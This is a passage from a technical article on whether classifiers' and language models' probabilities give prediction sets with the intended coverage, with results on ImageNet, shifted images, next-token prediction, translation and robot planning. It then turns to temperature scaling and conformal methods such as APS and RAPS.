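| DenseNet-161 | 89.4% | 11.2 | 2.8 | 94.2% | 23.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 11.8 | 3.1 | 94.3% | 22.9 | 8.1 |
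| VGG-16 | 89.5% | 13.4 | 4.8 | 94.3% | 24.6 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.5% | 15.5 | 5.7 | 94.3% | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| Inception | 88.5% | 75.4 | 6.3 | 93.7% | 142 | 20.3 |
| ShuffleNet | 89.1% | 28.9 | 6.5 | 94.0% | 58.7 | 19.3 |

The randomized rule does not overshoot its target on average, so the shortfall in coverage equals the network's overconfidence about its sets. After temperature scaling, this overconfidence was still 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points at the 90% target and 0.6 to 1.3 points at the 95% target. Errors of this size matter more as the target rises. At 95%, the sets missed the true label 12% to 26% more often than they should have, compared with 4% to 15% at 90%.

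The size of the sets is a bigger problem than their coverage. At the 90% target, the cumulative sets were about 3 to 12 times as large as top-k sets with slightly higher coverage. ResNeXt-101 is the clearest case. Its cumulative sets for the 95% target averaged 36 labels and contained the true label 93.8% of the time, while its five most probable labels contained it 94.5% of the time. This network was the most accurate of the nine and needed the smallest top-k sets for either target, yet its cumulative sets were larger than those of the much less accurate ResNet-18. It ranked the likely labels well but assigned too much probability to the unlikely ones.

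Most sets are also far from the average size of ten labels. When the threshold was raised slightly on labelled data to give 90% coverage, 58% of ResNet-152's sets had at most one label, and these contained the true label 88% of the time. Another 3% had more than 100 labels and contained the true label 97% of the time. The overall coverage is therefore so close to the target partly because undercoverage in some sets offsets overcoverage in others.

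### New photographs of the same objects

Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure, including the temperature fit, on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected test pictures. They could therefore use labelled pictures from the new collection to correct the probabilities. Coverage stayed between 88.8% and 89.7% at the 90% target, but the prediction sets had to be larger.

| Network | Labels in cumulative set, ImageNet | Same, V2 | Top-k size for 90%, ImageNet | Same, V2 | Coverage of top-5 sets, ImageNet | Same, V2 |
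|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 17.1 | 43.0 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 94.5% | 87.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.8 | 25.8 | 2.6 | 7.2 | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.5 | 35.3 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Inception | 75.4 | 145 | 6.3 | 21.8 | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| ShuffleNet | 28.9 | 66.2 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 88.3% | 78.1% |

The last two columns show the effect of the new pictures without any adjustment, because temperature scaling cannot change a top-5 set. Across the nine networks, top-5 coverage fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. Reaching 90% coverage on the new pictures took nearly three times as many labels as before with ResNet-152, and four times as many with ShuffleNet.

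### Why another study found coverage above the target

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) applied the cumulative rule, without randomization and with a target of 95%, to predictions that other researchers had published for an earlier comparison of methods. For an ImageNet network with no correction, the sets had 95.3% coverage and averaged 11 labels. All nine networks in the other study fell short of the same target, even after temperature scaling.

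Randomization is probably the main reason for the difference. Suppose a network gives its top label a probability of 0.99 on half of the pictures and is right on 98% of them. On the other half, the sets contain many labels, with a predicted mass of almost exactly 0.95 and a true coverage of 93.5%. The network is overconfident on both halves, but average coverage is $(98 + 93.5)/2 \approx 95.8\%$, because the predicted mass of the single labels exceeds the 95% target by 4 points.

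The randomized rule removes that overshoot by returning an empty set for about 4% of the confident pictures ($0.04/0.99$), which lowers coverage on that half to 94.0%. Coverage on the other half hardly changes, because the last label in a long list has a tiny probability. The average falls to 93.8%, which is below the target, although the same probabilities gave coverage above the target under the other rule.

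Temperature scaling does not explain the difference. Kompa and colleagues also tested a temperature-scaled network, and its coverage on ordinary pictures was even higher, at 96.1%. But the two studies used different networks, which may account for some of the difference in coverage and set size.

By the identity, the uncorrected network's coverage of 95.3% is compatible with an error of up to 4.7 points.

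### Distorted, shifted and rotated pictures

Kompa and colleagues then tested the same networks on altered pictures, without refitting anything. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. They also shifted CIFAR-10 pictures sideways, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappeared at the other. They shifted the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection the same way, and also rotated them by 15 to 180 degrees.

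The last column of the table gives the range of errors the identity allows. A negative number means the predicted mass was too low.

| Pictures | Coverage, 95% target | Labels | Possible error in predicted mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 95.3% | 11.0 | −0.3 to 4.7 points |
| ImageNet, distorted | 85.3% | 80.7 | 9.7 to 14.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.4% | 1.3 | −1.4 to 3.6 points |
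| CIFAR-10, shifted | 93.0% | 1.5 | 2.0 to 7.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, distorted | 82.3% | 1.8 | 12.7 to 17.7 points |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.7% | 1.0 | −4.7 to 0.3 points |
| MNIST, shifted | 48.0% | 1.8 | 47.0 to 52.0 points |
| MNIST, rotated | 47.2% | 1.7 | 47.8 to 52.8 points |

On ordinary MNIST digits, nearly every set contained a single label, which was nearly always correct. Coverage was almost 100%, against a target of 95%. On rotated digits, the sets still averaged fewer than two labels, but more than half of them missed the true one.

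The MNIST averages include extreme changes to the images. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, but its label in the test is still 6, so no classifier could be expected to get it right. With a rotation of 15 degrees, all seven methods that Kompa and colleagues compared had at least 95% coverage. The ImageNet figures come from a single trained network for each method, whereas the CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five networks.

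On distorted ImageNet pictures, the sets grew from 11 labels to 81. The network's probabilities spread out as the pictures became harder, but not enough to offset the fall in accuracy. Kompa and colleagues suggest using the average set size as a rough warning that the inputs have changed. This could work on ImageNet, but the increase on MNIST, from 1.0 label to 1.7, would be easier to overlook, even though coverage fell much further than on ImageNet.

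Some other ways of producing the probabilities did better. Averaging the outputs of several networks gave 97.0% coverage on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with 13 labels per set, and 92.3% on distorted ones, with 105 labels per set. The weakest method, which treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain, had 93.3% coverage on ordinary pictures and 77.7% on distorted ones. No method reached 95% coverage on the distorted ImageNet pictures.

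On distorted CIFAR-10 images, Kompa and colleagues ranked the methods by coverage and by ECE and got nearly the same order. Top-label ECE can therefore help to choose between methods, even though it cannot guarantee coverage. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels and the sets held one or two of them, so the top label accounted for most of the coverage. The agreement may be weaker on tasks that need larger sets.

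### Making a network over- or underconfident on purpose

Distorting a picture changes the accuracy, the ranking of the labels and the confidence. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) changed only the confidence, by dividing an object detector's scores by different temperatures. The detector is a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and assigns probabilities to 80 possible labels. They then built cumulative sets with a 99% target.

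The detector was already slightly overconfident, since its ECE was lowest at a temperature of 1.3 rather than 1. As Timans and colleagues made it more overconfident, coverage fell increasingly far below 99%. When they made it underconfident instead, the sets grew until they contained nearly all 80 labels. This happens because, when the probabilities are almost equal, each label has about $1/80 = 0.0125$, so 79 labels add up to only about 0.9875 and a set must include all 80 to reach 0.99.

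The sets also fell short of the 99% target on collections of everyday pictures and street scenes when the temperature was left unchanged. Coverage can exceed this target by at most 1 percentage point, so even slight overconfidence causes a shortfall.

These results apply only to objects that the detector found. Timans and colleagues discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.5 and counted a prediction only if its box overlapped enough with a true one, so a pedestrian the detector missed does not lower the measured coverage.

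### The next word in a text

The following tests used models from 2020 to 2022, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The tests still show how the rule behaves with a large vocabulary.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested top-p sets at 0.9 with OPT models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They checked whether each set contained the next token at 245,923 positions in 10,000 sentences from the English Wikipedia. They divided the positions into ten equal groups by the entropy of the predicted distribution, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

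For the 350-million-parameter model, all ten groups needed a threshold above 0.9 to reach 90% coverage, so plain sets at 0.9 fell short in every group. The required threshold was highest where the entropy was lowest. The results for the other model sizes were very similar.

The shortfall at low entropy understates the model's overconfidence. If the top token there has an average probability of 0.98, the probability in the set overshoots the 90% target by 8 points, so coverage below 90% means the model is overconfident by more than 8 points. At high entropy there is almost no overshoot, so the same coverage would imply a much smaller error.

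Larger models did not do better. The threshold needed to reach each target was higher than the target, and it rose moderately with model size. To check whether dependence between neighbouring tokens had affected their results, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the analysis by entropy with one token from each sentence and found a similar pattern.

The sentences averaged only about 25 tokens. Language models usually train on much longer passages, so some of the overconfidence may come from the lack of context.

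Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, measured the same kind of set at 0.9 for two OPT models on web text. They also tested two sizes of the translation model M2M100. The table gives set sizes as shares of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Task | Coverage, 90% target | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | Web text | 89.1% | 5% |
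| OPT, 1.3 billion | Web text | 89.5% | 5% |
| M2M100, 400 million | German to English | 92.1% | 48% |
| M2M100, 400 million | Japanese to English | 92.6% | 54% |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion | German to English | 83.4% | 38% |
| M2M100, 1.2 billion | Japanese to English | 79.6% | 42% |

On web text, the OPT models fell short of the target by a point or less. The larger model did slightly better, unlike in the Wikipedia test, but a 0.4-point difference between two models is little evidence against the trend Ravfogel and colleagues found. A set containing 5% of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has roughly 2,500 tokens. These sets were large and still slightly below the target, as one would expect when the overshoot is small.

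The larger M2M100 model translated better than the smaller one from both German and Japanese. From German, it scored 30.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, against 28.5 for the smaller model. Yet its sets fell 7 to 10 points short of the target, while the smaller model's sets exceeded it. By the identity, the larger model's predicted mass was too high by at least 6.6 points for German and 10.4 for Japanese. The smaller model may have been underconfident, or its overshoot may have outweighed some overconfidence, and coverage alone is not enough to tell which.

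All four translation results also required very large sets. M2M100 has about 128,000 tokens, so even a set with 38% of the vocabulary contains nearly 50,000. One possible reason is label smoothing, which developers often use when training translation models. It can keep the top token's probability near 0.90, close to the 90% target. If the top token has 0.88 and the others share the rest evenly, the set needs more than 20,000 of them to reach 0.90. Ulmer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that most of the smaller model's coverage came from sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens.

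They also sorted the positions into 75 bins by the size of the set. On German, the lowest coverage in any bin was 25% for the smaller translation model and 0% for the larger one. The larger OPT model also had a bin with 0% coverage, though its overall coverage was 89.5%. These minimums exaggerate the problem, because a bin that holds only a few positions can reach 0% by chance. But chance in a few bins doesn't explain the larger translation model's shortfall. Averaged over all positions, with bins above the target counted as having no shortfall, its coverage fell 8 points short for German and 10 for Japanese.

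In another test, Ulmer and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. On web text, coverage fell even at the lowest noise level, but the size of the top-p sets hardly changed. With the distorted ImageNet pictures, a user could have noticed a problem because the sets grew, but here the size of the sets would not have revealed it.

Both studies gave the models the true preceding tokens before each prediction, so the results apply to human text and do not show what coverage would be when a model continues its own output.

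### Multiple-choice plans for robots

Cumulative sets from a language model can also be far too cautious. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to plan a robot's next step. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model receives a description of the scene and an instruction, and it writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here".
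2. The model's next-token probabilities for the five letters serve as the probabilities of the options.
3. If the prediction set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If the set contains several, the robot asks a person to choose.

Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort three toy food items according to a person's preferences. The model had information about only some of these preferences. They wanted the plan to succeed in 75% of trials. In simulation, the cumulative rule with a nominal target of only 58% matched the success rate of their own method, which takes its threshold from labelled data. With that setting, the plan succeeded in 76% of 50 trials with the real robot. The sets averaged two options, and the robot asked for help in 72% of the steps.

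With a nominal target of 75%, the robot would have asked for help in 87% of the steps. The rule returns a single option only when that option's probability reaches the target, so the most probable option in those steps must have had a probability below 0.75.

A kitchen experiment with a mobile robot gave a similar result. At a nominal level of 76%, plans succeeded in 87% of cases, and the robot asked for help in 81%. When the robot always took the most probable option without asking, plans succeeded in only 62% of cases in the kitchen and 41% of trials at the table, so some of the model's uncertainty was justified.

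Success in these experiments is not the same as coverage. A sorting trial succeeds only if every step does. If a trial had three independent steps, 76% success would require about 91% at each step, which exceeds the nominal 58% by even more than the trial success rate does.

Two features of the task help to explain the excess. First, there are only five options, so adding one can push the set well past its target. If the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, a 58% target gives a set of two with a predicted mass of 0.80, which is 22 points too high. Second, several options may be equally good. If a person asks for a soda and the table holds a Coke and a Sprite, a model could correctly give each 0.50. The rule then includes both and the robot asks for help, although either drink would do. The excess caution therefore doesn't prove that the model was underconfident.

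Even in a simulation with one step and one correct option per task, the cumulative rule did not consistently match an 85% target. It deviated more when the instructions were more ambiguous, for instance when a person asked for a block "next to" a bowl but had a particular side in mind. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, they found that its letter probabilities were strongly biased towards options D and E and against A and B, regardless of the plans' merits.

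*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), another planning study, found the opposite problem. It tested Gemma3-1B, a small Google model, on tasks in a simulated grid world with six possible actions at each step. Before training for these tasks, the model gave a high probability to a wrong action on every validation question. The study did not build cumulative sets from these probabilities, but whenever the wrong action had a probability of at least 0.95, a set with a 95% target would have contained only that action. The study's own threshold, chosen on labelled data, had to admit all six actions to reach the target.

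The larger Gemma 3 4B would probably fall short of 90% coverage on MMLU in the same way. After post-training, its ECE on that benchmark was about as large as its error rate, so most of its 90% sets would contain a single letter and their coverage would be close to its 58% accuracy.

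## What do recalibration and held-out thresholds repair?

Labelled held-out data can improve prediction sets in two ways. Recalibration changes the probabilities to bring them closer to observed frequencies, but it does not guarantee coverage. Conformal prediction leaves the probabilities as they are and changes the threshold for including a label in a set. This guarantees average coverage even if the probabilities are meaningless, though the sets may then be too large to be useful.

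### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$f_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}.$$

The usual choice is the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. A value above 1 lowers confidence and a value below 1 raises it. Because $T$ is the only number to fit, a small held-out set is enough.

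If one label is $r$ times as probable as another, temperature scaling changes that ratio to $r^{1/T}$. The labels keep their order, so accuracy and top-k sets do not change. But the same power applies to every ratio, so $T$ cannot correct one label without changing the others. Suppose the classifier outputs (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) for coyote, wolf and dog on every picture, and the true probabilities are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). Coyote and wolf are in nearly the right proportion, but dog is much too low. The best temperature is about 2.8, which gives (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). Dog is now almost right, but coyote is too low and wolf is too high.

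This is still a large improvement. The excess cross-entropy falls from 0.14 nats to 0.01, and the cumulative set for a 90% target grows from two labels to three, as it would with the true probabilities. Vector scaling, which gives each label its own multiplier and offset, could match the true probabilities exactly in this example. But it can change the ranking of the labels, and with 1,000 labels it has 2,000 parameters to fit.

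A single temperature also cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, since it moves confidence in the same direction on every input. No recalibration of the outputs can separate inputs that received identical outputs, so the grouping loss remains.

### How much data full calibration takes

Cumulative sets reach their target on average if the model is fully calibrated. Fitting a more flexible correction to achieve full calibration would take many examples of each possible list of probabilities, because we would have to estimate the label frequencies for each list. If we round probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible lists for three labels and 92,378 for ten.

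Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that any test able to distinguish a fully calibrated model from one at distance $\delta$ from full calibration needs at least $(c/\delta)^{(k-1)/2}$ examples, where $k$ is the number of labels and $c$ is a constant.

The proof compares two situations in which the model's outputs are spread evenly over a huge collection of clearly different lists of probabilities. In the first, the label is drawn anew from the list's probabilities each time the list appears, so the model is fully calibrated. In the second, each list has one fixed label, drawn once from those probabilities, so the model is badly miscalibrated. The data look the same in both situations until some list appears twice. With $2^{99}$ possible lists for 100 labels, the first repeat would take around $10^{15}$ examples.

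The same construction shows that coverage requires much less than full calibration. Cumulative sets have almost the same average coverage in the two situations, because each fixed label was drawn with the predicted probabilities. A few thousand examples are enough to measure that coverage accurately, although they cannot show whether the model is fully calibrated.

The exponential cost applies to testing a model whose outputs are already given. Fishelson and Mohri (2026) show in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* that a forecaster who chooses the predictions can do better. In each round, their algorithm makes a forecast and then receives the outcome. With $d$ labels, its average calibration error is at most $\varepsilon$ after $d^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds is polynomial in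 $d$.

In each round, the algorithm stores a weighted average of past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on from the newest to the oldest. It then spreads its forecast over the averages stored so far, using the same weights. It doesn't use a picture or any other input, so the forecasts can be calibrated and still give no information about the case at hand. It also needs far too many rounds to run in practice. With 1,000 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number of rounds would be $10^{30}$ if the constant hidden in the exponent were 1.

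### Weaker targets for sets of labels

Since full calibration is impractical, several groups have looked for a weaker condition that still makes the total probability of a set reliable. Per-label calibration is not enough, as earlier examples showed, because errors in a label's probability can cancel across inputs and still leave a set's total wrong.

Gopalan and colleagues therefore apply the smooth calibration error, which allows only gradual corrections, to every group of labels $A$. With $f(A)$ for the total predicted probability of the group, the error is

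$$\sup_{A,\,\eta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in A\} - f(A)\big)\,\eta\big(f(A)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1. Their main definition, projected smooth calibration, is slightly stronger. They give an algorithm that can check it to within $\delta$ using $k^{O(1/\delta)}$ examples and steps, and that can repair a model without raising its squared error.

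This condition suits questions about a fixed group, such as "is this an animal?" It does not guarantee the coverage of cumulative sets, because their group of labels changes with the input. In the earlier four-label example, the model has two equally common outputs, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0) and (0.65, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05). Its 90% sets have only 87.5% coverage, even though the error in the formula above is at most 0.0025. The outputs are so close that a gradual $\eta$ changes little between them, but the cumulative rule includes the third label only for the second output. Gopalan and colleagues also considered sharp thresholds and showed that checking calibration for all of them is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

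Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, avoid this difficulty by fixing the rule in advance. For a rule that produces the set $C(X)$, they ask that each label's probability be right on average over the inputs where the rule includes that label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Y = k\}\,\mathbf{1}\{k \in C(X)\}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_k(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{k \in C(X)\}\big] \quad \text{for every } k.$$

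Adding these equations over all labels shows that coverage equals the average predicted mass, so a cumulative set with a 90% target has at least 90% coverage. This requires only one condition per label, rather than one for every possible list of probabilities.

The algorithm produces such probabilities online, learning the true label after each prediction. The remaining bias in each condition shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds in which the condition applied. The algorithm can serve many rules and targets at once and nearly match the cross-entropy of the best model it receives as input. The guarantee covers only the rules that the user listed beforehand.

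Someone who only wants to test an existing model can use a related measure. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, compare the benefit a user expects from a prediction with the benefit the user gets. If the benefit is 1 when the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, the expected benefit is the predicted mass $M(X)$, and their measure becomes

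$$\sup_{I}\; \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - M(X)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{M(X) \in I\}\Big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals. Taking the interval that contains every value gives the overall gap between predicted mass and coverage. Shorter intervals can reveal errors that cancel in the overall figure. The calculation uses one number per input however many labels there are, so it also works for a language model's vocabulary.

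A calibration target that needs few examples can be too weak to be useful. In *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025) group similar outputs into bins, weight each bin's error by the share of inputs in it, and combine the results with an exponent $p$. At $p = 1$ the weighted errors are added, and at $p = \infty$ only the largest counts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, recalibrating any model to an error of 0.1 takes about 100 examples at $p = \infty$, 40,000 at $p = 2$ and 16 million at $p = 1.5$. But a bin that holds less than 10% of the inputs cannot contribute an error above 0.1, so at $p = \infty$ a model whose outputs all fall in bins this small meets the target however wrong its probabilities are.

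### Split conformal prediction

If coverage is the only goal, there is a much simpler method. Split conformal prediction needs a trained model, a set of labelled examples that played no part in training, and a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. With 1,000 held-out examples and $\alpha = 0.10$, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 1,000 examples.
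2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at position $\lceil (1{,}000 + 1) \times 0.90 \rceil = \lceil 900.9 \rceil = 901$ as the threshold $\tau$.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most $\tau$.

Angelopoulos and Bates state that if the new example comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the set contains its true label with probability at least 90%. This guarantee holds regardless of the model's quality.

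The proof is a ranking argument. Put the score of the new example's true label together with the 1,000 held-out scores, and suppose there are no ties. All 1,001 examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The set contains the true label when the new score is no higher than the 901st smallest held-out score, which happens exactly when its rank is 901 or lower. The probability is

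$$\frac{901}{1{,}001} \approx 0.9001.$$

Ties can only raise coverage. Without them, coverage is at most $1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$, or about 90.1% in this case. Using the 900th score would have given 900/1,001, or slightly less than 90%, which is why the formula uses $n + 1$. The argument requires only that the examples are exchangeable (every order of them is equally likely), not that they are fully independent.

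The 90% coverage is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new inputs. With any one set of 1,000 examples, coverage is usually within about two percentage points of the target. The pseudocode in the paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues takes the 901st largest score, but the formula in the same paper requires the 901st smallest. Following the pseudocode would give about 10% coverage.

For cut-off sets, the score is one minus the raw probability of the label. If the 901st smallest score is 0.88, the sets contain every label with a raw probability of at least 0.12. This cut-off, which is justified by held-out data, replaces the mistaken cut-off of $\alpha$.

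For cumulative sets, the score can be the total probability of the labels ranked above $y$. On the ranger's blurred picture, that is 0 for coyote, 0.60 for wolf and 0.95 for dog. If the 901st smallest score is 0.93, the ranger adds labels until their total probability reaches 0.93, so the set for this picture contains coyote and wolf. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same number in their example. If sets with a predicted mass of 93% cover the truth 90% of the time on held-out data, a user who wants 90% coverage should ask for 93%. For an underconfident model, the threshold would be below 90%.

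### What poor probabilities still cost

The conformal coverage guarantee holds for any model, even a useless one. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random sample of the labels, large enough to reach the target. With 1,000 labels and a 90% target, each set would contain about 900 labels. Better probabilities can make conformal sets smaller and distribute coverage more evenly, but they do not raise overall coverage.

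Romano and colleagues introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS), which are conformal cumulative sets with randomization. A label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it plus a random fraction $u$ of its own probability, with $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the ImageNet tests by Angelopoulos and colleagues, APS raised the coverage of cumulative sets from just below 90% to almost exactly 90%. It did this by raising the threshold, which made the sets even larger than the uncorrected ones.

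To shrink them, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which penalize labels far down the list. If $r(y)$ is the rank of label $y$ and $\rho(y)$ the total probability ranked above it, the score is

$$s(x, y) = \rho(y) + u\,f_y(x) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; r(y) - k_0\big).$$

With $k_0 = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the first five labels have no penalty, the sixth has 0.01 and the 25th has 0.20. The user chooses $k_0$ and $\lambda$ on separate data. Any choice keeps the guarantee, because the result is just another score. The average number of labels at 90% coverage fell sharply:

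| Network | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 16.2 | 4.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 31.9 | 5.1 |
| Inception | 89.1 | 5.3 |

The penalty works because it replaces differences between tiny probabilities, which are mostly noise, with the rank. RAPS sets were smaller than top-k sets with the same coverage for all nine networks tested.

Coverage can be uneven even when it averages 90%. The next table sorts the sets from ResNet-152 by size, for three values of $\lambda$ and $k_0 = 5$. With $\lambda = 0$, RAPS is the same as APS.

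| Labels in set | Coverage, $\lambda = 0$ | Coverage, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Coverage, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| 2 to 3 | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 92% | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 91% | no sets |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 86% | no sets |
| More than 100 | 97% | no sets | no sets |

If the raw probabilities were the true ones, coverage would be 90% in every row. With APS, coverage instead rises with set size, as the last section described, and a strong penalty reverses this pattern. With $\lambda = 1$, no set has more than about five labels, so the sets for hard pictures miss the true label more often, and the sets for easy pictures offset this by containing it more often. Coverage is most even with a light penalty. When Angelopoulos and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to even out coverage, the largest deviation from 90% in any size group fell from 7.0 to 4.1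 points for ResNet-152.

Sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS) rely even less on the raw probabilities, keeping only the top label's probability $f_{(1)}(x)$ and replacing all the others with a constant $\lambda$. The score is $u\,f_{(1)}(x)$ for the top label and $f_{(1)}(x) + \lambda\,(r - 2 + u)$ for the label at rank $r \ge 2$. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.15$, the threshold is 0.93 and $u = 1$, which removes the randomness. A top probability of 0.90 then gives a set of one label, 0.60 gives three and 0.30 gives five. The top probability determines the size of the set, and the model's ranking determines which labels are in it. The top probability still has to be higher for easy inputs than for hard ones, or the sets will be no more adaptive than top-k sets.

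### Better calibration can enlarge conformal sets

Many researchers apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, assuming that better probabilities will give better sets. Dabah and Tirer (2024) tested this in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* by building conformal sets with a 90% coverage target before and after temperature scaling. All of their networks were overconfident, so the fitted temperatures were above 1.

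| Network and data | Temperature | Cut-off sets | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.3 → 11.1 | 2.7 → 4.3 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.7 → 4.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.3 → 9.1 | 2.9 → 5.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

After temperature scaling, coverage stayed at 90% and cut-off sets hardly changed, but APS and RAPS sets grew, by more than 70% in some cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied temperature scaling first, which probably accounts for part of the 10.4 labels they reported for APS.

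Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same effect with six calibration methods, including two that act during training. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 3.7% to about 2.3% but raised the average size of APS sets from 9.1 to 12.1 labels. On CIFAR-100, mixup, which trains on blended images, gave the lowest ECE of the six methods but the largest APS sets, at 12.5 labels compared with 4.9 for ordinary training. They also saw no clear effect on cut-off sets.

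This happens because a higher temperature lowers both the threshold and the probabilities of the top labels, but by different amounts. Suppose there are ten labels, and the held-out picture that determines the threshold is hard. Four labels rank above the true one, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, so the threshold is their sum, 0.90. The other six labels share the remaining 0.10 equally. On an easy picture, the top label has a probability of 0.96 and the other nine share the rest equally, so the set contains one label. At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.71, but the top label's probability on the easy picture falls further, to 0.62. Each of the other labels now has a probability of 0.04, so the set needs four labels to reach the threshold.

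Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold falls as the temperature rises. They need simplifying assumptions to show that the sets should typically grow, and a small minority of sets shrank in their experiments. The argument also suggests that temperature scaling should make sets smaller for an underconfident model, whose fitted temperature is below 1, but their experiments did not include one.

The larger sets have the advantage of more even coverage across labels. Dabah and Tirer averaged the deviation from 90% coverage over the 5% of classes where it was largest. Temperature scaling reduced this average from 16.0 to 13.8 points for APS on ImageNet with ResNet-152, and from 12.6 to 9.0 on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50. For cut-off sets, which were the smallest, the average on ImageNet was about 23 points before and after temperature scaling.

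A user who mainly wants small sets can choose the temperature to produce them. *Delving into Temperature Scaling for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Xi and colleagues, fitted the temperature to bring the threshold close to the true labels' scores. For a ViT on ImageNet, this reduced APS sets from 14.6 labels to 2.3 and RAPS sets from 6.9 to 1.8. With a ResNet-18, temperatures below about 0.2 made APS sets larger again because the computer rounded the smallest probabilities to zero. Dabah and Tirer recommend using one temperature to calibrate the probabilities a model shows people and another to build its sets.

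Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence about the top label by moving probability to all the other labels, including hundreds that are almost certainly wrong. This improves the top-label ECE but enlarges the sets, because the cumulative rule has more small probabilities to add up. Correct probabilities would not necessarily give large sets.

### Coverage for each input

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over inputs, and no method can usefully guarantee it for every input without assumptions about the data. Suppose an input is so rare that it almost certainly does not appear among the held-out examples. The data would then look the same whichever label was true for that input. A method that guarantees 90% coverage there, whichever label is true, must therefore include each possible label about 90% of the time. With 1,000 labels, its set for that input would contain about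 900 of them on average. A method could meet the guarantee by returning all labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise, but these sets would give the user no information about the true label.

Prediction sets can achieve a target coverage within each label or group of inputs if each has its own threshold, chosen using only the held-out examples that belong to it. The ranking argument then applies within each group. A 90% target requires at least nine examples per group, because with eight the threshold would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. Separate thresholds for ImageNet's 1,000 labels therefore require at least 9,000 examples, and many more if coverage is to be close to 90% for each label.

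Noarov and colleagues can provide coverage within overlapping groups, such as age bands and regions, by adding a condition for each group to their online algorithm. They can also add a condition for each set size, which addresses the uneven coverage that APS showed. In both cases, the user has to name the groups in advance, so a group that nobody thought of can still have poor coverage.

### Changed inputs

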